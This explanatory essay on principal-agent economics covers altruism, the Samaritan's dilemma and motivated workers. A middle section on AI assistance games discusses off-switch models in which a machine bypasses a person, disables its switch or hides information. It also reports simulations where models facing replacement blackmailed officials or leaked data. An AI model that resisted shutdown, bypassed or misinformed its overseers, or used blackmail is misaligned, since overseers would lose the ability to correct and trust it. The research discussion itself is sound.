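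Ely and Välimäki show that these losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run aims. The owner of a fleet of lorries might return to a mechanic even after he has replaced four engines. She would expect to lose 0.28 on the fifth lorry, but there is an 18 per cent chance that an honest tune-up will show her she can trust him. If she has at least two more lorries to bring after that and does not discount the future much, the trial is worthwhile. An honest mechanic who knows she will come back has much less reason to fear replacing the fourth engine. Similarly, a director who expects to work with a manager for years has more reason to give him another chance than a donor who pays for a single project.

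## Does caring about the agent's welfare help or hurt?

A director who has worked with a manager for years may come to care about him as well as about the clinic. Much of the economic research on such concern is about families, where the person with the money usually cares about the people who depend on it. Gary Becker gave an optimistic account in his Rotten Kid theorem of 1974. As Bergstrom (2005) summarises it in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, if the head of a household cares about the other members and gives money to all of them, even a selfish member does best by maximising the whole family's income.

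### Why a selfish brother may go to work

Suppose a woman has 10 and her brother, who has nothing, could earn 4. She always divides their combined money equally. Working would cost him 3 in fares and tools, which she subtracts before dividing the total. If he stays at home, they get 5 each. If he works, the total is 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 and they get 5.5 each, so he works even if he cares nothing for her.

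Bergstrom presents the general argument as a two-stage game. Family members first choose what to do, and their choices determine the family's total income. The head of the family then divides that income. If each person's share rises whenever the total rises, everyone wants the total to be as large as possible.

The head must also be rich enough to keep giving. Suppose the brother had 8 and could raise it to 12 by doing something that cut his sister's income from 10 to 4. The total would fall from 18 to 16, but he would end up with 12 instead of 9 because she could not take any of it back.

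She must also give last. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, credits this point to Jack Hirshleifer, who cited *King Lear*. Once Lear has given everything away, his daughters have nothing to gain by treating him well.

### Costs that the gift ignores

Now suppose that working costs the brother no money but is unpleasant, and that he would pay 3 to avoid it. If he works, they have 14 between them and he gets 7, which is worth only 4 to him after subtracting the 3 for discomfort. He gets 5 by staying at home, so he doesn't work, even though working would add 4 to their total and the discomfort is equivalent to losing only 3. His sister's generosity acts as a 50 per cent tax on his earnings, while he bears all the discomfort.

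If she divided well-being equally instead of money, she would let him have 8.5 and keep 5.5. He would also be left with 5.5 after the discomfort, so he would work. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, found the general condition for a result like this. Each person's utility must have the form

u_i = A(a)·x_i + B_i(a),

where x_i is the money that person i receives and a is the list of everyone's actions. B_i can differ from person to person, but A must be the same for everyone. An extra dollar then adds the same amount to anyone's utility, so nobody can attract a larger share by changing what a dollar is worth to him. In the example, A is 1 and the brother's B is −3 if he works.

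This solution requires the sister to know how unpleasant the work is. If he persuaded her that the discomfort was worth 5, she would let him have 9.5, and he would be left with 6.5 instead of 5.5. A principal who cares about the agent's welfare therefore gives the agent a reason to exaggerate how unpleasant the work is.

Even a sister who knows how he feels may not compensate him for his discomfort. Suppose each person's utility from money is its logarithm, and she wants to maximize the sum of their utilities minus his discomfort. She will still divide the money equally, because being tired doesn't make another dollar more useful to him. If his work raises each person's share from 5 to 7, each gains 0.34 in utility from money. If his discomfort is 0.5, she wants him to work, because their combined gain of 0.67 is larger than that. But he stays at home, because he gains only 0.34 himself.

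In Bergstrom's own example, leisure makes money more enjoyable for a child. The child can take too much leisure because her parents' money then does more for her. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) finds that the theorem can survive some manipulation of this kind. This requires the head to treat the children's utilities as substitutes, shifting help towards one child when another's well-being becomes more expensive to raise.

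Saving creates a similar problem. Suppose the brother has 8 to spend over two years, and his sister will have 10 next year and will again divide whatever they both have then equally. Each dollar he saves adds only 50 cents to what he can spend next year. With logarithmic utility, he spends all 8 this year and receives 5 from her next year. If she could fix her gift at 4.8 in advance, he would save 1.6 and have 6.4 to spend in each year. He would prefer this, and she would keep 5.2 instead of 5.

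Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, show how one party can free-ride on another's concern, and discuss compulsory social security as a partial remedy. The two parties may also be a social bureau and its client, or two units of one organisation. For example, a clinic that expects head office to rescue it has little reason to keep a reserve.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

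The economist James Buchanan described how generosity can do harm in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. Sescon reproduces the essay's main example in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Samaritan's ranking listed first.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
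| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. The recipient knows this, so he works less, and she gets her second-best outcome. She could get her best outcome if he believed she would help only if he worked, since he prefers working with help (a payoff of 3) to being idle without it (1). But her threat to withhold help isn't credible. Because she cares what happens to him, refusing to help if he stayed idle would lower her own payoff from 3 to 1.

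Buchanan also described a "passive" version, in which the Samaritan would rather not help someone who works but can't bear to abandon someone who doesn't. Sescon points out that this game has two equilibria. In one, the Samaritan refuses to help and the recipient works. In the other, the recipient is idle and the Samaritan helps. A recipient who can give up work before the Samaritan decides can therefore force her to help.

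Buchanan wanted Samaritans to show "strategic courage" by accepting the pain of refusing help now to get better behaviour later. If the ranks in the table were amounts, a Samaritan would lose 2 in a year of refusing an idle recipient and gain 1 in every later year if the lesson worked, so she would break even after two more years. According to an article in ProMarket, Buchanan thought modern people too "soft" for this. The article also notes that his Samaritan helps in order to change the recipient's behaviour and gets no pleasure from giving. If she enjoyed giving enough, she wouldn't mind the recipient's idleness and would face no dilemma.

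*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show the courage that Buchanan recommended.

A Samaritan who can't trust herself to refuse may protect herself in wasteful ways. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. For example, before her brother decides whether to work, the sister could pay a charge of 0.3 to lock 7 of her 10 in an account until it is too late to give him any of it. If he stayed at home, she could give him only 3. If he worked, they would have 13.7 between them, and she could still give him the 2.85 he needed to have half. His half would be worth 3.85 to him after the discomfort of working, which is more than 3, so he would work. She would end up with 6.85 instead of 5, and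 he would end up with 3.85 instead of 5.

### Threats and promises at work

Bernheim and Stark add that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayals. Suppose a director finds out at the end of each year whether her manager visited the villages. The visits are a burden of 3 to him, and losing his job would leave him 12 worse off. If he hasn't made them, the clinic would gain 5 by replacing him. If she gives his welfare a weight of a, she will dismiss him only if 5 is more than 12a, so the threat of dismissal works only when a is below about 0.42. A kinder director would keep him, and because he knows this, he doesn't make the visits.

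Her promises, by contrast, become more credible when she cares about him. Suppose she offers him an unwritten bonus of 6 for making the visits, which no court will enforce. Once he has made them, paying costs her 6 but also gives her satisfaction worth 6a. If breaking her promise would lose her future benefits worth 4, she pays only if 6(1 − a) is at most 4, so a must be at least one third. The economists Robert Dur and Jan Tichem, in their work on altruism between managers and employees, also conclude that altruism makes a threat of dismissal less credible and a promised bonus more credible.

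In this example, a director with a weight below one third can use only the threat, and one with a weight above 0.42 can use only the bonus. Between those weights, she can use both. Whether caring hurts her therefore depends partly on whether she has money for bonuses.

### Staying firm

The sister whose brother dislikes work could solve her problem without waste by giving him 4.5 before he decides and letting him keep whatever he earns. He would work, because he would gain 4 at a discomfort of 3, and both would end up with 5.5. She wouldn't have to refuse him more money later, because if he stayed at home she would top him up to only 5. If she gave him just 3 in advance, she would have to refuse the top-up, because otherwise he would count on it and stay at home.

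Dijkstra proves that an altruist who gives first gets her ideal outcome only if the recipient's action, on balance, affects nobody but himself. If the brother's 4 went to his sister instead, he would take the 4.5 and stay at home. An employee's work mainly benefits someone else, so paying a selfish manager generously in advance won't by itself get him to visit the villages. But if the director decides what to give the manager only after he has worked, he can exploit her sympathy, as the brother did.

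A rule that sets conditions in advance can avoid both problems if the giver sticks to it. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* presents an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s as evidence that private organisations can adopt such rules for themselves.

Buchanan also suggested handing the decision to an agent instructed to follow rules chosen in advance. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, describe his wish for institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare programmes. In the dismissal example, a director with a weight of 0.5 would never dismiss the manager, but a supervisor with a weight of 0.2 would. If she lets the supervisor decide, the manager makes his visits and keeps his job. This is another exception to the ally principle, because she does best to appoint someone who cares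 less about the manager than she does. Delegating works only if she can't overrule the supervisor, since otherwise the manager will appeal to her.

Large organisations don't necessarily provide this firmness. *Bureaucratic Altruism in International Transfers* argues that the Samaritan's dilemma can have further perverse effects when foreign aid passes through official and private agencies, partly because the aid affects many people instead of a single recipient.

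Help in kind can work better than money, depending on what is given. Sescon imagines a farmer who works four hours a day on a small plot and doesn't grow enough to eat. Food that just covers the shortfall leaves his hours unchanged, but more food might cut them to two. If he has spare land, a small tractor and some training might raise his hours to eight. Without spare land, he might rent out the tractor and work less. Sescon concludes that the dilemma arises when help replaces the recipient's effort, not when it makes that effort more productive.

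In data on Philippine households, Sescon finds that larger gifts and remittances generally go with fewer hours of work, but with more hours among people who already work a lot. The dilemma could explain the general pattern, but so could relatives sending more money to people who can't find work.

The clinic's driver helps because he makes the visits less tiring, whereas a larger flat salary would not get the manager to leave the station.

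### When caring raises effort

Concern for the manager also helps when the director sets an enforceable bonus before he starts work. In the standard model of motivated agents, she holds the bonus down because it leaves the manager with more than he needs to take the job. If she cares about him, she minds this less. With a weight of a on his payoff, she chooses b to maximise

(V − b)(b + m) + a(b + m)²/2,

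where the last term is a times his payoff. At her best choice, his effort is

e = (V + m)/(2 − a).

When the principal has no concern for the agent, effort is half the first-best level, as before, and at a = 1 it equals the first-best level. The table gives the results for V = m = 0.4.

| Director's concern, a | Bonus | Effort | Director's own payoff | Manager's payoff | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
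| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The manager needn't care about her, so this requires less of him than a common payoff would. But she is being generous with the charity's money, and its donors may have other priorities. She must also avoid paying him extra out of sympathy in bad years. If she always gave him an extra 0.1 after a failure, his stake in success would fall by 0.1, and so would his effort.

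When only the manager cares about the other's payoff, his concern raises effort directly. With no bonus and a weight of one half on the director's payoff, his effort is 0.6 instead of 0.4.

People can also care too much about each other and too little about themselves. Suppose the director and the manager can each do the other a favour that is worth 1 to the person who receives it and costs the giver 3. If each considers only the other's payoff, both do the favour and both lose 2. Game theorists call this a Berge equilibrium, in which each person's choice is the best one for the other. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) studies which social goals any set of rules could get a society of such people to achieve. When people may have any strict preferences, the only efficient goals that rules can achieve are dictatorial, meaning they always follow one person's wishes. If the director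 and the manager gave their own costs the same weight as each other's gains, neither would do the favour.

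## What if only the principal knows the goal?

In most of the models so far, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't, but in LaCroix's guessing game only the principal knows the number. Computer scientists use a richer version of that game, called an assistance game, to model how an AI system could help someone whose wishes it doesn't know. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. She can't write her goal down completely, so the machine has to infer it from what she does.

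Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. Chance first draws a state of the world, s₀, and a goal, θ, from a distribution that both parties know. Only the person sees θ. In each period t, both see the current state s_t, choose their actions h_t (hers) and r_t (the machine's), see each other's actions, and receive the same reward R(s_t, h_t, r_t; θ). The next state depends, partly by chance, on the current state and both actions. The best pair of rules maximises

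E[Σ γ^t · R(s_t, h_t, r_t; θ)],

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each period relative to the one before.

Because the payoff is common, the best pair of rules is an equilibrium, as it was for the director and manager. This pair is also easier to find than in most team problems, because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner could solve the game by tracking the state and the machine's probabilities for each possible goal. This takes exponentially less computation than solving the general problem, in which decision-makers see different things.

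### Why the person should teach

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method, infers a person's goal from her behaviour by assuming that she acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she can sometimes do better by taking the robot into account. In their example, each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

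Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

| She makes | Value of her items | Robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
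| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that expects her to do so will still respond in the same way, so these rules form an equilibrium. Tastes as balanced as hers are uncommon in the example, so teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ exactly would raise it only to 69.28.

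Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn goals. In one case, during an expert demonstration, the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so it learned little about the rest of the map. During a teaching demonstration, it visited both good areas. Across the 500 goals, teaching demonstrations gave better results on every measure.

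### A robot that nobody can correct

A robot that takes no account of teaching may be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build a structure from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot will each add one more. In design A, both new blocks go at the side. In design B, one goes at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out 80 per cent sure that she wants B.

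If the principal puts her block on top, the robot takes this as proof that she wants B and completes B. If she puts it at the side, her move fits both designs. A "literal" robot, which assumes that she acts as if alone, expects this move every time from someone who wants A and half the time from someone who wants B. Its confidence in B therefore falls only to 67 per cent, and it still completes B. If the robot starts out more than two thirds sure that she wants B, it will complete B whatever she does.

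A "pragmatic" robot considers that the person may be trying to tell it something. If robots occasionally slip, someone who wants B does best to put her block on top, because a literal robot will then be certain that she wants B. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, and completes A however unlikely that goal seemed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if it yields a separate set of actions for each goal and sending the signal never makes the task itself go worse.

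The pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one if she isn't teaching. Suppose she acts as if alone, and there is an 80 per cent chance that she wants B. When she wants B, she will put her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong design. It will be wrong 40 per cent of the time overall, compared with 20 per cent for the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots nevertheless give people more control. That is true here, because someone who knows the code can get either design from the pragmatic robot but only B from the literal one.

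The person and the machine may have to learn such a code by trial and error. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game with many rounds in which only the person sees the goal, which can change each round. With ten possible goals and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of rules the two could follow. The paper gives fast methods that let the person and the machine, learning separately, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. No fast method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, meaning that two classes of computational problems are the same, which few computer scientists believe. The machine must also see the shared reward after each round, which a real assistant often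 can't.

### The off switch

A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In their model, the machine is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution for it. The machine can act without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

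A rational person allows the action only if U is positive. Compared with the best the machine could do without her, waiting therefore gains

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action's value, U, could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, but waiting is worth 8 because the principal stops the action when it would be harmful. The machine defers to her for the same reason that a director could leave every decision to a manager she fully trusted.

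If the person sometimes errs, the machine may do better to act without waiting for her decision. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability ε. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12ε, so the machine should act at once if ε is above one third. That threshold falls to about 2 per cent if the machine is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. A machine that is certain of U has reason to defer only to someone who never errs, even if it is wrong about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

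They also give a general formula for when the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′ its slope. Then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(she overrules the machine's best guess).

The machine has more reason to wait if it is less certain and if the principal's decisions depend more closely on U. But a designer who makes the machine more uncertain than necessary also makes it less useful, and in the paper's simulations this loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from.

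The result also requires the machine to be trying to serve the person's interests, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. Waiting must not take too much time or trouble, since in the example a loss of more than 4 from the delay would outweigh the gain. If the machine has other ways to learn about U, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The person must also know everything relevant that the machine knows.

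### When each sees only part of the situation

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this last assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even a perfectly helpful machine should sometimes bypass a perfectly rational person. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the machine knows which system its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each case.

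| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. She refuses on the old system, where the code would lose 1 on average, and agrees on the new one, where it gains 2. Their expected payoff is 1. If the machine instead runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code, she makes the same choices, but the expected payoff rises to 1.75.

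If the machine could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would get 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine can always defer without loss if it can tell her everything it has seen, or if it has seen nothing relevant that she hasn't. It never needs to defer if she can tell it everything, or if it already has all her relevant information.

Between these extremes, better information never lowers the best payoff they can achieve, but it can make the machine defer less. In a variant of the example, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the woman sees only the first digit, the machine should always wait. If she sees the whole number, the machine should run one of its two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Giving the machine more messages to choose from can also make it defer less. In the most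 extreme cases, adding one message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In these examples the woman gains when the machine bypasses her, but a machine with its own aims might also bypass her, and she could hardly tell the difference. She could insist that it always wait. In the first example this rule would lower the payoff by 0.75, but it would do no harm if the machine could report which code it had. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proves that, in an adapted version of the game, a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee that the machine accepts correction.

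### Hiding things from someone with the same goal

A helpful machine may also have reasons to hide information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) say that a machine interferes if it shows the person less than it could have while otherwise getting the same result. They prove that it never needs to do this if it has no private information. But suppose she must choose one of several versions of a program, and only the machine knows which versions work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is hide the versions that don't work.

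If she knows how the machine chose what to hide, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the machine's whole rule of behaviour, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of rules, one for her and one for the machine, that avoids interference in this sense. If the machine can send her unlimited messages without penalty, it doesn't need to hide individual items either.

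A machine may also hide the truth to find out what the principal wants. Suppose it needs to know whether she prefers computers built around graphics chips or ordinary ones, but only ordinary ones are available today. If she simply picks whichever computer she likes best, the machine can learn her preference by making one of them look like it's built around a graphics chip. It wouldn't need to do this if they could exchange unlimited messages.

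A principal who makes mistakes may decide better with less information. Suppose one setting of a command is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She would learn from a long manual which setting is better and by how much, but from a summary only which is better, so she would expect that setting to be worth 4. In the paper's model of human error, she is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference looks small, so she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The gain is under 2 per cent, and a machine that underestimated her could easily hide something she needed.

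### Which problems carry over to machines

All these models assume that the machine shares the person's goal. LaCroix argues that machines, unlike employees, have no inherent values and so no inherent conflict with their principals. On his account, conflicts of objectives arise with machines because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. For example, a police force that wants to reduce crime may use a program that learns from arrest records. Arrests depend partly on where officers already patrol, so the program keeps sending them back to the same areas.

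If LaCroix is right, the losses from private effort don't automatically carry over to machines. A program doesn't get tired, so it doesn't have that reason to stop at half the best effort. But even a machine with the right objective can lack facts, fail to coordinate or face a problem too hard to compute.

Hidden information carries over to agents built on language models, and Rauba and colleagues describe several sources of it. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text, its context window, so whatever it has read stays private unless it passes it on. Its behaviour also depends on a vast number of numerical weights, which engineers can read but can't easily interpret. It may not reveal the reasoning behind an answer, or may give an explanation that doesn't match what produced the answer. A supervising program can't just ask for everything, because if ten agents each fill their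 context windows, a supervisor with a window of the same size can hold only a tenth of the material. A human supervisor may need longer to check the work than to do it.

Rauba and colleagues also think that training can give a model goals that nobody specified. They cite simulations in which some models facing replacement blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information. They call the problem moral hazard if a system is already secretly working against its principal, and adverse selection if it hides its aims until after deployment. LaCroix's argument is about where a machine's goals come from, so it does little to reassure someone who has to use a system that already has the wrong ones.

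## What happens when goals are matched in organisations and experiments?

A clinic whose staff believe in its work may do better than other clinics because the staff work harder, but they may also be more capable, agree more about methods, or talk to each other more. Comparing committed workers with uncommitted ones can't separate these explanations, because people choose where to work. The most informative studies assign people to causes at random or follow the same people as their leaders change.

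### Stuffing envelopes for the other side

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, used the 2012 American presidential election to create some workers who shared their employer's goal and others who opposed it. They first surveyed students at Middlebury College about their politics. A few weeks later, 207 of the students came to a laboratory to address envelopes and stuff them with campaign letters for independent voters in Ohio. Carpenter and Gong randomly assigned each student to work for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney for 15 minutes. All received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar for each letter.

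| Average letters completed | For the student's own candidate | For the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| $20 only | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| $20 plus a piece rate | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| All students | 15.6 | 9.1 |

Students who worked for their own candidate completed 72 per cent more letters than those who worked for the other candidate. Much of the gap came from refusals, with about a third of the mismatched students completing no letters, compared with one of the 104 matched students. Among those who did some work, matched students completed 19 per cent more letters.

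The 72 per cent figure compares people who share a goal with people who oppose it. In the standard model of motivated agents, the least motivated manager is indifferent (m = 0), whereas a Democrat who stuffs letters for Romney has a negative m. To find an indifferent group, Carpenter and Gong looked at students who had chosen in the earlier survey to keep all of a possible $100 instead of giving some to a campaign. These students completed 12.8 letters on average. Compared with this group, sharing the goal raised output by 27 per cent and opposing it lowered output by 43 per cent.

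Who kept the money was not random, so this split is less reliable than the overall gap. But a comparison with the students' earlier work shows a similar pattern. Before the campaign task, students in both groups had each stuffed about 14 letters for the College without pay. The matched students then completed about two more letters for their candidate than they had for the College, and the mismatched students about five fewer, even though some of them were now earning a piece rate. Experiments with charities, which few people oppose, have also found smaller effects, and Carpenter and Gong list gains of 10 to 32 per cent.

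In the standard model, a bonus raises effort by the same amount however motivated the agent is. In this experiment, piece rates added 5.4 letters for mismatched students and 1.9 for matched ones. Carpenter and Gong explain this by assuming that each further letter for a good cause brings less satisfaction than the last. A simpler explanation is that the matched students were already close to the number of letters anyone can stuff in 15 minutes. The published version, Carpenter and Gong (2016), also concludes that pay works mostly on mismatched workers. But matched students on a flat $20 still completed more letters than mismatched students on a piece rate, who earned more than $25 on average.

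The model also predicts that a principal will offer a smaller bonus to an agent she knows is motivated. In an experiment by Leonie Gerhards that Carpenter and Gong describe, motivated agents worked harder, but the principals did not realise they could pay these agents less for performance.

The matched students wanted the same candidate to win as the campaign did, but they may not have cared how much their letters contributed. *Political Activists Are Not Driven by Instrumental Motives* reports two field experiments with party activists and finds no sign that the chance to persuade voters or advance their careers motivates them. It suggests that they value expressing their support. A student with that motive would stuff letters eagerly but might not hand them over to someone who worked faster. The letter-stuffing experiment also can't show whether the matched students did enough, because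 nobody knows what a letter was worth to either campaign.

### Civil servants under a new president

Most US federal officials keep their jobs when a new president takes office, so many of them end up working for a president from the other party. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) use these changes to compare the same officials under presidents of their own party and of the other party. They link personnel records for 1997–2019 to voter registrations, and study more than 15,000 procurement officers, who help choose the government's contractors and monitor their work.

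The data cover 1.08 million contracts for services and building works. On average, a contract cost 18.6 per cent more than expected. When the officer belonged to the president's party, the overrun was about 1.1 percentage points smaller, a reduction equal to 6 per cent of the average overrun. The effect was similar in the change from George W. Bush to Obama and in the change from Obama to Donald Trump, so it does not depend on one party or president.

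Nearly all the effect came from contracts worth at least $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. Alignment cut overruns on these contracts by 1.8 percentage points, or $1,800 on a $100,000 contract. For smaller contracts, the estimated effect was 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Alignment also reduced delays on contracts the government expected to last at least 148 days, by about 4 per cent of the average delay.

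Spenkuch and colleagues compare each officer with herself, so differences in ability between officers can't explain these results. Ability does matter in procurement. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, found that greater competence in a government bureau reduces both overruns and delays. Spenkuch and colleagues also checked whether aligned officers received fewer or easier contracts, or had more to gain in promotion from doing well, and found no sign of either.

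Spenkuch and colleagues think the most likely explanation is morale. In a government survey with 5.6 million responses, employees who were more likely to be Democrats reported being more willing to work hard and feeling closer to their organisation's mission when a Democrat was president. The survey does not record party membership, so the researchers estimated it from each person's sex, minority status and department. They call this evidence suggestive.

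Better communication may also play a part. In the same survey, alignment was associated with more trust and with more frequent and constructive feedback from supervisors, though these differences were smaller than the ones in morale. The study also cannot separate shared goals from shared beliefs, because members of a party tend to have both. An officer may want clean rivers as much as the new administration does, but think its plan for them is useless. She would then put little work into the plan, as Van den Steen's model predicts. Her response to a bonus might distinguish her from an officer who doesn't care about rivers, but the data cannot be used to test this because procurement officers' pay is not directly tied to results.

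The same records show that presidents appoint allies where they can. Political appointees are 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. But appointees hold only about one in 400 federal jobs, and the party balance of the career civil service hardly changes with the president.

### Reminding workers of the mission

An employer who can't choose new staff may be able to convince existing staff that they share its goal. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, tested this with 710 community health workers in Haripur, a district of Pakistan. The workers are supposed to visit every household in their area each month, but nobody monitors the visits and their salary is fixed. They had held the job for 15 years on average.

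Khan randomly assigned the workers to groups. In three monthly sessions, the mission group watched a video of the district's health officer describing the programme's purpose, then discussed it with a facilitator. Workers in the pay group could earn 25 rupees for each household they visited beyond their usual number, up to 500 rupees a month, or 2.9 per cent of their salary. Another group received both treatments. Interviewers asked ten randomly chosen households in each worker's area what she had done. The table adds Khan's estimated effects to the results for workers who received neither treatment.

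| | Neither | Mission | Pay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households visited in a month | 35.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Antenatal check, if the worker visited a pregnant woman | 35.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Tuberculosis screening, if she visited | 36.0% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 40.5% |
| Households with children that reported diarrhoea | 28.7% | 21.4% | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| Children with timely vaccinations | 88.8% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 94.4% |

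Pay produced the most visits but did not significantly change what workers did during them, while the mission sessions produced fewer extra visits but made visits more thorough. This partly supports the warning that a bonus for one task draws effort away from others. The bonus neither raised nor lowered the quality of a visit, and more visits gave workers more chances to do their other tasks. If pregnant women were as likely to be visited as other households, about 12.7 per cent got a check in a given month with neither treatment, 16.5 per cent with pay, 17.2 per cent with the mission sessions and 17.6 per cent with both. By this rough count, the small bonus did nearly as well as the mission sessions.

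Workers who received both treatments made fewer visits than those who received only the bonus, so they gave up money they could have earned. Khan attributes this to their spending more time on mothers and children and travelling to more distant homes. He finds no evidence that pay displaced their motivation, since they did at least as much as workers who received only the mission sessions.

The sessions also included training in basic skills, so Khan gave another group the training without any discussion of the mission. That group's visits did not rise significantly. Workers who discussed the mission alone with a facilitator improved about as much as those who met in groups, which makes pressure from colleagues an unlikely explanation. The mission group did not feel more closely watched than the others, but they were more likely to agree that the programme's mission was close to their own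 thinking. A year later, Khan's team telephoned the workers and asked whether they would list households with pregnant women or children. In the control group, 61 per cent agreed to do this unpaid, and the share was about 10 percentage points higher in the mission group.

Khan therefore varied how closely workers thought their goals matched their employer's. The workers may have come to care more about mothers and children, or to believe that their visits did more good. They may also have liked hearing a senior official praise them in the video. Any of these would raise effort in the standard model, and the experiment does not separate them. The published version, Khan (2025), also reports that the training improved visits, other tasks and children's health.

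### Stars instead of money

In an experiment in Zambia, rewards worked better on people who already cared about the cause. *No margin, no mission?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, 2014) describes how a public health organisation recruited hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka to sell female condoms and teach customers about HIV. The researchers randomly divided 1,222 stylists in 205 neighbourhoods into four groups. One group received no reward, one kept 10 per cent of the price of each pack, one kept 90 per cent, and one received a thermometer-shaped display with a star for every pack sold.

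Over a year, the stars more than doubled sales. Ashraf and colleagues estimate that the stylists would have sold 23,102 condoms if all of them had received stars, compared with 12,562 with the larger margin, 12,006 with the smaller one and 10,732 with no reward. To check whether the display itself attracted customers, they gave some other salons one that looked the same but showed average sales in the area, and it had no effect.

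The weak effect of money is poor evidence about pay in general, because the sums were tiny. Even the larger margin was about 9 US cents a pack, so the average stylist, who restocked nine packs in the year, would have earned about 80 cents. Money did seem to increase sales among the poorest stylists.

Ashraf and colleagues measured rather than varied how far stylists shared the goal. They gave each stylist 12,500 kwacha, about $2.50, and invited them to donate some of it to a hospice for HIV patients. Stylists who gave more than the median sold 51 per cent more than the average stylist without rewards. They also responded more to both kinds of reward. J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*, a summary by a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, reports that the stars had more than twice as much effect on motivated stylists as on others.

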